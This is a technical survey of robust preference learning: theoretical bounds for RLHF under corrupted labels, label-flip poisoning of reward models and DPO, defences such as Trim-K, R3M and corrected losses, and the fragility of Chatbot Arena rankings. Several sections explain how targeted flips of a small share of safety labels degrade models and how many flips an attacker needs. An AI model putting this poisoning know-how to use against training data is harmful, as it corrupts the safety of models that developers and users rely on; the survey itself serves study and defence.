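Both algorithms need the data to cover only a target policy, the one the analyst hopes to match. The relative condition number α compares the variation in the target policy's feature differences to the variation in the data, taking the largest ratio over all directions. The generalized coverage ratio ν measures how well the data support the target policy's average features. Neither condition implies the other, and the theorem with the √ε rate assumes both.

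### The three bounds at 1% corruption

With uniform coverage, the suboptimality gap is at most of order

((H³ + √(Hd))/ξ) × ε × exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))),

where L is the greatest length of a sequence's feature vector and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With a bounded relative condition number, it is at most of order

H²dκ√(αε) + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(αε)^(1/4),

and with a bounded generalized coverage ratio, at most of order νκH²d^(3/2)√ε. Here κ is the steepest slope of the curve that turns win probabilities back into score gaps. It is at least 4.

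The table shows the values of these formulas at ε = 1% and δ = 5%. κ, exp(2L), the coverage constants and all hidden factors are set to 1, which favors all three formulas.

| Coverage assumed | Leading rate | That power of ε at 1% | Bound for H = 10, d = 10 | Bound for H = 1, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | roughly ε | 0.01 | 140 | 0.6 |
| Relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 132 | 2.8 |
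| Generalized coverage ratio | √ε | 0.10 | 316 | 3.2 |
| Largest gap possible | | | 63 | 6.3 |

In the ten-step problem, all three bounds exceed the largest possible gap, so they don't rule out even the worst policy. The powers of H and d matter more than the power of ε. For one step, the bounds look useful before accounting for ξ. With ten features, ξ is at most about 0.1, which raises the uniform-coverage figure from 0.6 to about 6.

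The rates are also a poor guide at this level of corruption. The bound for uniform coverage includes the slowly growing factor exp(√log(1/(2δε))), which is about 14 here. Multiplying ε = 0.01 by this factor gives 0.14, which is worse than √ε = 0.1. The product is smaller than √ε only when ε is below about 0.36%. In the bound with the relative condition number, the ε^(1/4) term is larger than the √ε term only when ε is below about 1/(H³d), or 0.01% for the ten-step problem.

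The paper's summary table leaves out the factor exp(2L). L can be as large as √H, so the factor can reach about 560 for ten steps. Zhou and colleagues found a related error in the 2024 version of the proof, where an inequality pointed the wrong way. Correcting it multiplies the bound by 1/γ, where γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible score gap. If the favourite in the most lopsided pair wins 95% of the time, 1/γ is about 21.

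### When only the labels are false

Zhou and colleagues get better rates for an easier problem. Their adversary can inspect the data and change any ε fraction of the labels, but can't change the features. Each sequence is a single step, such as one response to a prompt. With uniform coverage, ordinary maximum likelihood with a cap on the weights is enough, and the error in the weights is of order ε/(γξ) plus sampling error.

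This follows from the same balance of pull and curvature as for a single pair of items. If no feature difference is longer than 1, changing a label changes the total pull by at most 1, so εN false labels change it by at most εN. The curvature is at least γξN in every direction, and dividing the change in pull by the curvature gives ε/(γξ). The argument also holds for altered features if the analyst rejects any difference longer than 1, because a bad comparison then still has a pull of at most 1, and losing an ε share of the honest comparisons lowers ξ by at most ε. So under uniform coverage, the reward fit has an error proportional to ε even without trimming.

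Without uniform coverage, they add a pessimistic step and get a gap of order √ε under a bounded relative condition number, improving on the ε^(1/4) of Mandal and colleagues. When the data contain rewards instead of comparisons, the best known rate is also √ε, but the known lower bound is only of order ε, and nobody has shown which is tight.

These bounds are still loose. Suppose there are ten features, ξ = 0.1, and the better response in the most lopsided pair is preferred 95% of the time. At ε = 1%, the bound for uniform coverage allows a gap of about 2.1, ignoring constants, while the best and worst responses differ in reward by only 2.94.

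### Privacy noise before or after the adversary

Raters may want to keep their answers private, especially about money or health. Randomized response, a survey technique from 1965, reverses each label with a known probability f before anyone stores it. No single stored label then reveals much about its rater. Zhou and colleagues apply the usual correction for a known flip rate to each label z, which is 0 or 1, replacing it with

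(z − f)/(1 − 2f)

in the likelihood. Let c = 1/(1 − 2f). At f = 26.9%, a common textbook setting, c is 2.16, so a reported win counts as 1.58 and a reported loss as −0.58.

An adversary can shift the estimate more by changing labels after the randomization than before it. If it changes a label before, the correction treats the false label like any other, and the label's value moves by 1 on average. If it changes the stored label afterwards, the value moves by c, from −0.58 to 1.58. Suppose A truly beats B 60% of the time and the adversary turns 10% of all labels from wins for A into losses. This lowers A's estimated win rate to 50% if done before the randomization and to 38% if done after.

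With uniform coverage, the bound on the error due to corruption is of order ε/(γξ) if the adversary acts first and cε/(γξ) if it acts last. Without uniform coverage, the corresponding change is from √ε to c√ε. Zhou and colleagues believe that the factor c is unavoidable under uniform coverage, but suspect that a better method could reduce it to √c otherwise. Stronger privacy makes the stored labels a more attractive target. At f = 47.5%, each label altered in storage does 20 times the damage of one altered at the source.

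Another experiment trained a language model, GPT2-large, with rDPO, a version of DPO with the same correction. The data were 1,697 synthetic pairs of financial advice in which the preferred answer was always the less risky one. Another language model compared the trained model's answers with those from before preference training. With 10% corruption and f = 26.9%, the trained model won 69.6% of the time when corruption came first and 65.4% when it came last. The standard deviation across five runs was about 5 points, so that difference could be chance. With f = 37.8%, the rates were 64.4% and 58.6%, with standard deviations below 3 points, which is better evidence of a difference. The corruption was mild, though, because it affected randomly chosen labels.

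### Policies that aren't linear

The results so far assume linear rewards or an equivalent form for the policy. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) drops this restriction. It works with any class of candidate policies, including neural networks, provided that the class contains the ideal policy for a certain training objective and that its policies imply bounded rewards.

The starting point is χPO, a variant of DPO. Let u be the trained model's probability of giving a response divided by the original model's probability of giving it. DPO uses a multiple of log u as the response's score, and χPO uses a multiple of u + log u. When u is large, the extra term grows much faster than the logarithm, so a high score raises the response's probability only modestly. This builds in pessimism, and the guarantee needs coverage only of the target policy, whereas DPO needs coverage of every policy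 in the class.

Zhou and colleagues then replace the log-likelihood with the Brier score, (y − p)². A false label can change a comparison's Brier score by at most 1, but there is no fixed limit on how much it can change the log-likelihood. The fitted win probabilities therefore have a mean squared error of order ε plus sampling error, whatever the policy class. At ε = 1%, the typical error is about ten percentage points.

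Turning errors in probabilities into a guarantee for the policy is expensive. The part of the gap due to corruption is at most of order

e^(2R) √𝒞 √ε,

where R is the largest possible reward and 𝒞 is the average of u over the target policy's own responses. (The full bound has one more factor, which is at least 1.) If the target policy always gives a response that the original model gives 1% of the time, 𝒞 is 100. With R = 2.94, the bound at ε = 1% is then about 360, although the gap can't exceed 2.94. It becomes informative only when fewer than about one label in 1.5 million is bad. The theorem does establish that the loss vanishes as the corruption does and the data grow. According to Zhou and colleagues, an earlier guarantee for a robust form of DPO left a gap for general policy classes that never closed, even with random flips at a known rate.

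The adversary is also weaker here, since the paper assumes Huber contamination of the labels. If the labels are corrupted after the privacy noise is added, √ε becomes √(cε). A trusted company can avoid this interaction between privacy and corruption by collecting the raw labels and adding randomness only when it selects the final policy. The errors due to privacy and corruption then add, and the privacy guarantee covers prompts and responses as well as labels. However, the company must draw the policy at random from the whole class, favoring policies that fit the data better, and no efficient way to do this is known for large classes.

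An extension handles cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), which the Bradley–Terry model can't represent. It looks for a policy that no other policy in the class beats more than half the time. This requires data that covers more than a single target policy.

### Several agents with different preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to n agents that act together, such as cars at a junction. Each data point contains two joint behaviour sequences and n labels, one for each agent's preference. The adversary may rewrite a fraction ε of the data points and can falsify all n labels in each.

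The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. The error measure is the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone. The weakest usable assumption is unilateral coverage, which means that the data cover an equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent. Covering only the equilibrium isn't enough, because the analyst can't tell whether an agent would gain from a deviation that never appears in the data.

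Nika and colleagues again fit each agent's reward by trimmed likelihood. They bound the Nash gap by order n times nearly ε under uniform coverage and n√ε under unilateral coverage. These powers of ε match the best ones for a single agent. To reach √ε, they need the gradient of the Nash gap with respect to the rewards, which they can't observe. They approximate it with a robust estimate of the difference in average features between the two policies that generated the data.

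Both algorithms have to check every joint policy, which is impractical with more than a few agents. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions in a single situation. A third algorithm finds a weaker solution, a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal coordinates the agents and none of them gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. It keeps the n√ε rate, and its running time grows roughly as (nd)^(log(1/ε)). With ten agents, ten features and ε = 1%, that is still more than a billion steps.

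### The distance from language models

Three assumptions behind these guarantees fail for large language models. Rewards are not linear in a fixed list of features. The features are also not known in advance, because the network learns them, partly from the comparisons that may be corrupt. A developer could restore both assumptions for the reward by freezing the network and fitting only its last layer. But the guarantees also assume ξ ≥ 5ε, and if that layer has 4,096 inputs, this condition allows at most about five bad comparisons in 100,000.

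The third assumption is that the analyst knows ε or an upper limit on it. Trimming uses this value to decide how much data to discard, and the pessimistic methods use it to set the size of the confidence set. If the value is too low, the set may exclude the true reward, and if it is too high, the policy may be needlessly cautious. Maximum likelihood and rDPO can run without ε, but the analyst can't calculate how much to trust the result.

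The bounds also depend on what counts as a step. If a whole response is one action, H is 1 and the bounds are tightest, but the number of possible actions is extremely large. If each word is an action, H is 500 for a 500-word response, and H³ is 125 million.

Tests on language models are scarce. The GPT2-large experiment used a neural network that the accompanying theorem doesn't cover, and random rather than adversarial corruption. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world with linear rewards and leave fine-tuning language models to future work. Nika and colleagues have not yet run their algorithms.

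## Flipped preference labels in reward models and DPO

These guarantees have little bearing on language models, so most of the evidence on those models comes from experiments in which researchers flip some preference labels, retrain the model and measure the change. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this with reward models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and about 102,000 pairs of responses from safety datasets. They flipped labels either at random or on pairs chosen for their importance to safety. They then used RewardBench, a public test, to measure how often each retrained model preferred the better of two responses. The table gives the results for the smaller model.

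| Labels flipped | Safety, random flips | Safety, chosen flips | Chat, random flips | Chat, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.3% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 0.5% | 93.2% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 89.1% |
| 1% | 91.9% | 79.7% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| 2.5% | 92.0% | 78.1% | 88.3% | 87.7% |
| 5% | 92.8% | 71.8% | 84.1% | 91.3% |

Flipping about 510 chosen labels, 0.5% of the total, more than doubled the error rate on safety, from 7.7% to 16.9%, while flipping ten times as many at random left it almost unchanged. A developer who looked only at the chat score would have missed this increase. Flipping a chosen 0.5% of the labels also lowered the larger model's safety score, from 94.9% to 86.9%.

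Shi and colleagues raised the smaller model's safety score to 94.2% by discarding the 4% of pairs that seemed to contribute least to safety. But they used the original labels, so this doesn't show that the method can undo the effects of an attack.

### Why each flip has a fixed effect

DPO scores a response as β log u, where β is a positive constant and u is again the trained model's probability of giving the response divided by the original model's. Most of the theory assumes a log-linear policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ). The vector ψ contains fixed features of the prompt and response and has norm at most 1, and θ contains the weights adjusted in training.

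For one pair, let v be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The score gap is z = β(θ·v − b), where b depends only on the original model, and the loss is −log σ(z). Its gradient with respect to θ is

−β(1 − σ(z)) v.

Flipping the label changes the signs of v, b and z, so the gradient becomes βσ(z) v. The two gradients differ by βv, which doesn't depend on θ, so the difference stays the same throughout training.

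*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bases its analysis of attacks on this identity. The identity generalises the fact that reversing a result between two items always changes the total pull by 1. Anyone who has the features can calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts, and the effects of several flips add up.

### How many labels an attacker needs

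Suppose an attacker wants training to end at a particular target policy. Training stops where the total gradient is zero, so the flips must cancel g, the gradient of the honest data at the target. Each flip contributes at most 2β because v has length at most 2, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. Since g is a sum over the whole dataset, doubling the dataset with the same mix of pairs roughly doubles the minimum number of flips. Deciding whether any set of flips adds up to the required vector is NP-hard in general.

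Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which an attack cannot reach its target exactly. For example, no K flips can do so if ‖g‖ is greater than √K times the largest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the vectors βv. A developer with trusted labels could check this condition for an especially harmful target. Even if it holds, an attack might still cause a smaller shift in the same direction.

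Yang and colleagues tested their algorithms on comparisons between Reddit replies from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). The tests were small, with seven flips in 50 pairs or ten in 401. In each test, they chose a set of flips, used the resulting policy as the target, and checked whether the algorithms could recover the set. In the 50-pair test, the algorithms found all seven flips, and the retrained policy was at a distance of 0.224 from the clean policy and about 0.012 from the target. So chosen flips do have the predicted effect, but the tests don't show that an attacker can reach any policy it likes, because every target was already known to be reachable by flipping labels.

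An attacker who adds new pairs has more freedom than one who only flips labels, because it can also write the responses. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) prove that adding a number of pairs proportional to the size of the clean dataset is enough to impose a target policy. This holds for DPO and for RLHF with a separate reward model. The result is only an upper bound on the number of pairs an attacker needs, although Yang and colleagues cite it as the number itself.

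The corresponding lower limit for DPO is much weaker. If the attacker must hit the target exactly, it is about

λ‖θ_target − θ_ref‖²/0.28 − n,

where n is the number of clean pairs and λ is the strength of a penalty for moving θ away from its starting value θ_ref. With λ = 1 and a distance of 10, this is zero or less once there are about 360 clean pairs. However, the counting argument for flips fills the gap in log-linear DPO. An added pair also changes the gradient by at most 2β, so the required number does grow with the dataset.

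Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO resists attack better than RLHF when the target is far from the starting policy. Their comparison relies on the weak lower bound, so it is informative only when the clean dataset is small or the target is very far from the starting policy.

### R3M: a separate shift for each label

The L1 penalty that finds outliers in video ratings also works with a neural reward model. In R3M (robust reward modeling for RLHF), Bukharin and colleagues fit the reward function r and their sparse shifts δ_n together by minimising

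Σ_n [ −log σ(Δ_n + δ_n) + λ|δ_n| ],

where Δ_n is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Training alternates between the two. With r fixed, the best shift is

δ_n = max( log(1/λ − 1) − Δ_n, 0 ),

and with the shifts fixed, r takes an ordinary gradient step. The formula costs almost nothing to compute.

If the model gives the recorded label a probability of at least 1 − λ, the shift is zero. Otherwise, the shift raises that probability to exactly 1 − λ, which caps the label's pull at λ. With λ = 0.5, a label that contradicts the model's prediction has a pull of 0.5, however low the model's probability for it.

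Because the cap applies only to surprising labels, it exaggerates score gaps in honest data, much as trimmed likelihood does. For the earlier honest record of 80 wins to 20, the pulls at λ = 0.5 balance when 80(1 − p) = 20 × 0.5, where p is the fitted win rate of the better item. This gives p = 0.875 and a fitted gap of 1.95, compared with 1.39 for maximum likelihood. If an adversary reverses ten of the wins, R3M gives a gap of 1.30 and maximum likelihood gives 0.85.

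Bukharin and colleagues prove an error bound for a simplified setting in which each of d prompt-response combinations has its own reward. If at most s of the N labels have a nonzero shift, and the shifts and rewards are bounded, the mean squared error of the fitted reward gaps is at most a constant times (s + d)/N. The error therefore approaches zero as N grows, provided that s grows more slowly than N. If s is no larger than d, the bound has the same order as for clean data.

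But the proof sets λ = 1 in the formula above. No pull can exceed 1, so the cap never applies, every fitted shift is zero, and R3M reduces to maximum likelihood with bounded rewards. The guarantee therefore holds without the shifts and does not show that R3M can find the false labels.

The experiments provide better support. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on labels generated from known rewards, with three kinds of noise at three levels each. R3M had a higher average return than maximum likelihood in 26 of the 27 settings. Under the harshest noise, which flipped the labels on the clearest quarter of the pairs in each batch, R3M reached only 16% to 26% of the return from training on the true reward, compared with 8% to 21% for maximum likelihood.

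One kind of noise is simulated by dividing all the rewards by a constant before applying the Bradley–Terry model, which makes every choice noisier but creates no outliers. R3M did better under this noise too, so discounting false labels can't fully explain its advantage. Bukharin and colleagues also chose each method's settings by the performance of the resulting policy, which may favour R3M because it has one more setting to tune.

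The DPO version adds δ_n to the gap between the DPO scores. It was tested on Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta, without corrupting any labels. With another language model as judge, the trained model beat the model it started from on 64.1% of 800 dialogue prompts, compared with 59.9% for ordinary DPO. On summaries, it won 62.1% of the time, compared with 57.7%. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither difference is conclusive on its own. A simple alternative, dropping doubtful pairs and training again, did slightly better on summaries (62.6%) but worse on dialogue (55.1%), and took twice the compute.

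R3M gave a nonzero shift to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. The shifted labels matched the judge's choices less often than the others did, which suggests that some of them were mistakes.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

The rDPO loss in Zhou and colleagues' experiment comes from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, who proposed it in 2024. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, test it alongside a defence of their own. The loss applies the usual correction for random flips at a known rate ε, so a recorded label counts as (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) of a vote for the preferred response and −ε/(1 − 2ε) of a vote for the other. With ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) as the ordinary loss, the corrected loss is

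L(z) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

If the unflipped label has a score gap of z, the recorded label has a gap of z with probability 1 − ε and −z with probability ε. The average corrected loss is (1 − ε) L(z) + ε L(−z). The ℓ(−z) terms cancel, so this equals ℓ(z).

Because ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, this equals ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε). The correction adds a constant pull towards every recorded label, whether the label is true or false. At ε = 30%, the extra pull is 0.75. When flips are random, the extra pull from the correct majority offsets the effect of the false labels, on average.

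When an adversary chooses which labels to flip, each flip has 1/(1 − 2ε) times its usual effect, or 2.5 times at ε = 30%. The same is true of labels that an adversary changes after privacy noise is added.

### Dropping the pairs with the largest effect

Yang and colleagues propose a defence called Trim-K Robust-DPO, which needs an upper limit K on the number of flips. The method gives each pair an impact score s = β‖v‖, drops the K pairs with the highest scores and runs DPO on the other N − K. A flip changes the direction of v but not its length, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't alter the scores.

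Like Čížek's symmetric trimming, Trim-K ignores who won and does not try to guess which labels are false. It would be useless for estimating a separate score for each item, because v would then contain one 1, one −1 and zeros, giving every pair the same impact score. Soft-Trim-K, a gentler version, keeps all the pairs but reduces the weights of the K pairs with the highest impact scores, with the largest reductions for the highest scores.

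Dropping pairs causes an error even if every label is honest, because the remaining pairs have a different average gradient. Any flips among the remaining pairs add to it. Let S be the sum of the K largest impact scores and s* the next largest score. Yang and colleagues prove that the average gradient after trimming differs from that of clean DPO by at most

(S + Ks*)/N + Ks*/(N − K).

The bias from dropping honest data is at most (S + Ks*)/N, and the effect of the flipped labels that remain is at most Ks*/(N − K). The error in θ is at most the sum of these two bounds divided by the smallest curvature of the loss.

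### Comparing the guarantee with no defence

Ordinary DPO already has a simpler guarantee. By the flip identity, K flips change its average gradient by the sum of K vectors βv, divided by N, and the length of this change is at most S/N. The Trim-K bound also includes S/N, so it is never smaller than the bound for ordinary DPO. If all pairs have the same impact score s and K is 30% of N, the bound is 0.3s for ordinary DPO and 1.03s for Trim-K. If K pairs have much higher scores than the rest, the two bounds are nearly equal.

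A sharper form of the theorem uses the actual bias from dropping honest data instead of an upper bound on it. The resulting bound can be smaller than S/N, but calculating it requires the honest labels, which the defender doesn't have. Soft-Trim-K approaches ordinary DPO as its weights approach 1, and its sharper bound approaches S/N. Dividing by the curvature is unlikely to help Trim-K either. A pair's contribution to the curvature is proportional to ‖v‖², so dropping the pairs with the longest v usually lowers the curvature.

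Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't rank the methods. It bounds Trim-K's error but doesn't show that Trim-K is better than using no defence, so the evidence for using Trim-K has to come from experiments.

### Thirty per cent of the labels flipped

The main test used 160,000 SHP pairs, with each response represented by 384 features from a small text model with fixed weights. In 22% of the pairs, both responses had the same features, so those labels had no effect. Yang and colleagues chose 48,000 labels to flip in one of three ways: at random, by highest impact score, or to push training toward a target policy in the opposite direction from the one training on the original labels would reach.

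The table shows how far each trained policy ended up from the policy that ordinary DPO learns from clean data. The measure is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over 100 candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and zero means the two policies are identical. "Penalty" means a term added to the loss that grows as θ moves away from its starting value. WDPO is designed to handle changes in the population of raters.

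| Method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Corrected loss | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
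| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Targeted flips moved the policy seven times as far as the same number of random flips under ordinary DPO. The corrected loss did best against random flips and worst against targeted ones, as expected from its larger response to each flip.

Trim-K's best result, a divergence of 0.018, came in a test that favored it, because the attack flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K drops. No false labels remained, so all of the error came from the missing data. The divergence of zero on clean data is also a favorable case, because it requires the analyst to know that there are no flips and set K to zero. With K left at 48,000, the divergence on clean data was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

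Against targeted flips, Trim-K did worse than no defence. It dropped only 42% of the flipped pairs, removing 20,232 false labels and 27,768 true ones. This lowered the share of false labels only from 30% to 25% and removed many of the most informative correctly labelled pairs.

The penalty was much more effective here. On its own it reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered it to 0.118, so the penalty accounts for 93% of the combined improvement. WDPO did better, at 0.103, but its divergence from the clean policy was almost as large when there were no flips.

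The remaining evidence for trimming is that it gives a further 9% reduction when the analyst already uses a penalty. A control experiment shows that the impact scores contribute to this reduction. Yang and colleagues kept the penalty in place and compared Trim-K with dropping the same number of pairs at random. Against targeted flips, Trim-K ended closer to the clean policy in all ten trials, by 0.009 on average. Dropping pairs at random did better when the flips were random or there were none.

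### Smaller attacks and other datasets

A 30% attack is extreme, and Yang and colleagues call it a stress test. They also ran targeted attacks of different sizes on 6,000 pairs from each of SHP, HH-RLHF (dialogues with an AI assistant, judged for helpfulness and harmlessness) and UltraFeedback (responses rated by an AI system). The divergences in this table cover only two responses per prompt, so they aren't comparable with those above.

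| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

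With 5% of the labels flipped, none of these defences beat ordinary DPO on any dataset. The penalty matched ordinary DPO at around 10% and helped considerably at 30%, where adding Trim-K lowered the divergence by a further 0.001 to 0.004. Trim-K without the penalty was worse than no defence on all three datasets at 30%.

In another experiment, they flipped 20% of the labels and chose K by comparing each result with the clean policy, which a real defender couldn't do. The best K was zero in eight of nine runs without the penalty, but with the penalty it was usually the largest they tried, 32% of the data.

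Language models are not log-linear, and the effect of a flipped label depends on θ, so impact scores calculated before training can become outdated during training. Yang and colleagues ran a first test of this on a neural network with eight hidden units and fixed text features. After a 30% targeted attack, the divergence was 0.213 for ordinary DPO, 0.141 with the penalty, and 0.115 with both the penalty and Trim-K. Recalculating the impact scores every 500 steps reduced the last figure to 0.106.

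## Chatbot Arena: a first place that depended on two votes

Attackers usually have to falsify hundreds or thousands of preference labels to change what a model learns from them. On a public leaderboard, a handful of votes can decide which model ranks first, even if nobody has tampered with them.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can type a prompt and get answers from two anonymous language models. The user then votes for one answer or declares a tie. The site turns these votes into Bradley–Terry scores and ranks the models by them. Since the Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties, the usual fit counts each decisive vote as two wins for the same side and each tie as one win for each side. According to *Arena-Rank*, a description of the ranking code by LMArena, the company that runs the site, the current version also reweights the data to treat models with few votes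 fairly and calculates a confidence interval for each score.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that they needed to delete only two votes from an early public dataset of 57,477 votes on 64 models to change the leader.

### Finding the votes that matter

Trying every pair of votes would take about 1.65 billion refits. Huang and colleagues instead adapted a shortcut that Broderick, Giordano and Meager introduced in 2020 for statistical analyses in general. It gives each vote n a weight w_n, which is 1 if the vote counts and 0 if the analyst deletes it. The fitted scores then depend on the weights, and the gap between models A and B changes with w_n at the rate

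∂(θ_A − θ_B)/∂w_n = (e_A − e_B)ᵀ H⁻¹ x_n (y_n − p_n).

Here y_n − p_n is the vote's pull and H is the curvature matrix. The vector x_n again marks the two models in the vote with 1 and −1, while e_A and e_B pick out the scores of A and B. This is the influence of the vote on the gap. (The published formula has an extra factor of p_n(1 − p_n), which would make upsets look unimportant. It is probably a misprint, because the search did pick upsets.)

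The search for a new leader works as follows:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. For the leader A and a rival B, calculate the influence of every vote on the gap between them.
3. Select the K votes whose deletion should narrow the gap most. The method simply adds up the separate effects, so this only requires sorting.
4. If the predicted gap is negative, delete those votes, refit the scores and check that B really does lead.

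The program tests the top five by comparing models inside the group with models outside it, starting with the closest pairs. It processes a dataset of about 50,000 votes in less than three minutes on a laptop.

The refit rules out false alarms, but the search can miss a smaller set of votes because it adds up the separate effects of deletions and ignores how one deletion makes the next more powerful. Suppose a model has won two votes and lost ten against its only opponent. This sum predicts that deleting both wins will lower the model's score by 1.0, but the score actually falls to minus infinity. Every count from this method is therefore an upper limit on the number of deletions needed.

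### 505 wins to 495

Suppose there are only two models, and A has won 505 of 1,000 votes against B. The gap is log(505/495), or 0.020. The curvature is 1,000 × 0.505 × 0.495 ≈ 250 and each of A's wins has a pull of 0.495, so deleting one narrows the gap by 0.495/250, or about 0.002. Deleting ten of A's wins produces a tie, and deleting an eleventh puts B ahead. If ten votes were deleted at random instead, the chance that all ten were wins for A would be about one in a thousand.

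Collecting more votes at the same win rate makes the lead more certain but doesn't change the percentage of votes an adversary would have to delete. At 505,000 to 495,000, the gap is still 0.020, but its standard error falls from 0.063 to 0.002. A's lead is then ten standard errors, which is beyond reasonable doubt, yet deleting 1% of the votes, all of them wins for A, still produces a tie. According to the abstract of a 2026 keynote on the method at ICML, a machine learning conference, sensitivity depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and "does not disappear as data accrues".

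In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues cite the usual test, under which a finding is questionable if deleting less than 1% of the data changes it. With two items, a lead that is just statistically significant at the 95% level fails this test if there are more than about 38,000 votes. Failing the test is therefore not evidence that the lead arose by chance.

### Nine rankings compared

Huang and colleagues ran the search on seven sets of votes about AI models and two sets of sports results.

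| Ranking | Comparisons | Deletions that change the leader | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | 24,069 | 61 | 0.25% |
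| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis, ten players | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The basketball figures need a correction because the source file lists every game twice, once for each team. Of the 17 deleted rows, 14 form seven such pairs, so the deletions involve only ten different games.

Lower places on Chatbot Arena were often just as fragile. Deleting a single vote swapped the models in 10th and 11th place, and deleting a different one swapped those in 20th and 21st. But moving another model into the top three took 29 deletions.

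MT-bench was the only AI benchmark to pass the 1% test. It has 80 carefully written questions with follow-ups, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the questions and the expert judges explain its robustness. But the version with an AI judge also passed, so expert judges can't be the whole explanation. MT-bench also compares only six models, and the gaps between them may be wider. Having the experts and the crowd judge the same set of models would settle the matter, but nobody did this.

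Percentages of the whole dataset also exaggerate the difference in robustness. Each vote involves two models, and MT-bench has far fewer models, so the average model takes part in a third of the votes on MT-bench but only 3% of those on Chatbot Arena. Changing the leader takes 8% of the average model's votes on MT-bench and 0.1% on Chatbot Arena. MT-bench is therefore about 74 times as robust by this measure, compared with nearly 800 times by percentages of the whole dataset.

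### Two losses to weak models

Both deleted votes on Chatbot Arena were losses for GPT-4-0125-preview, an OpenAI model from January 2024. One user asked how to write Python classes that other people could install, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b, a small open model. The other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV, and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Vicuna's answer breaks off mid-sentence, and many of StripedHyena's suggestions have little to do with C++.

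Huang and colleagues name different models as the original leader in different parts of their paper. Deleting a model's losses can only help it, so the model that lost these two votes must have moved up when they were deleted. The appendix that reproduces the answers attributes both losses to GPT-4-0125-preview, so the original leader was GPT-4-1106-preview, the version from November 2023. The paper also ranks Vicuna-13b 43rd in one place and 22nd in another. StripedHyena was 45th.

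The search picked upsets because they have the strongest pull. If a top model should beat one near 45th place nine times in ten, a loss to that model has a pull of 0.9. Suppose the second-placed model had taken part in 2,000 votes, each adding 0.2 to the curvature of its score, for a total of 400. Deleting two such losses would then raise its score by about 2 × 0.9/400 = 0.0045. If that was enough to overtake the leader, the leader's predicted win rate against the second-placed model was at most 50.1%.

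Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model, to compare the answers. It favoured GPT-4's answer both times, and they suggest that the votes may be outliers. This is weak evidence, since GPT-4's answer was longer and came first in both prompts, and AI judges are sensitive to length and order. A model with a 90% chance of winning each vote also loses one in ten on average, even if no voter makes a mistake. Deleting these two votes as errors would bias the ranking unless the analyst also deleted the leader's own unexpected losses.

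### Deleting, adding and reversing votes

Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to added and reversed votes. A reversal again counts as a deletion plus an addition. If A leads B by 505 wins to 495, deleting ten of A's wins, adding ten wins for B, or reversing five of A's wins produces a tie.

The table shows how many changes their search needed to replace the leader, next to the earlier deletion counts. Each search could change at most 5% of the data.

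| Ranking | Deletions (Huang and colleagues) | Deletions (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversals | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
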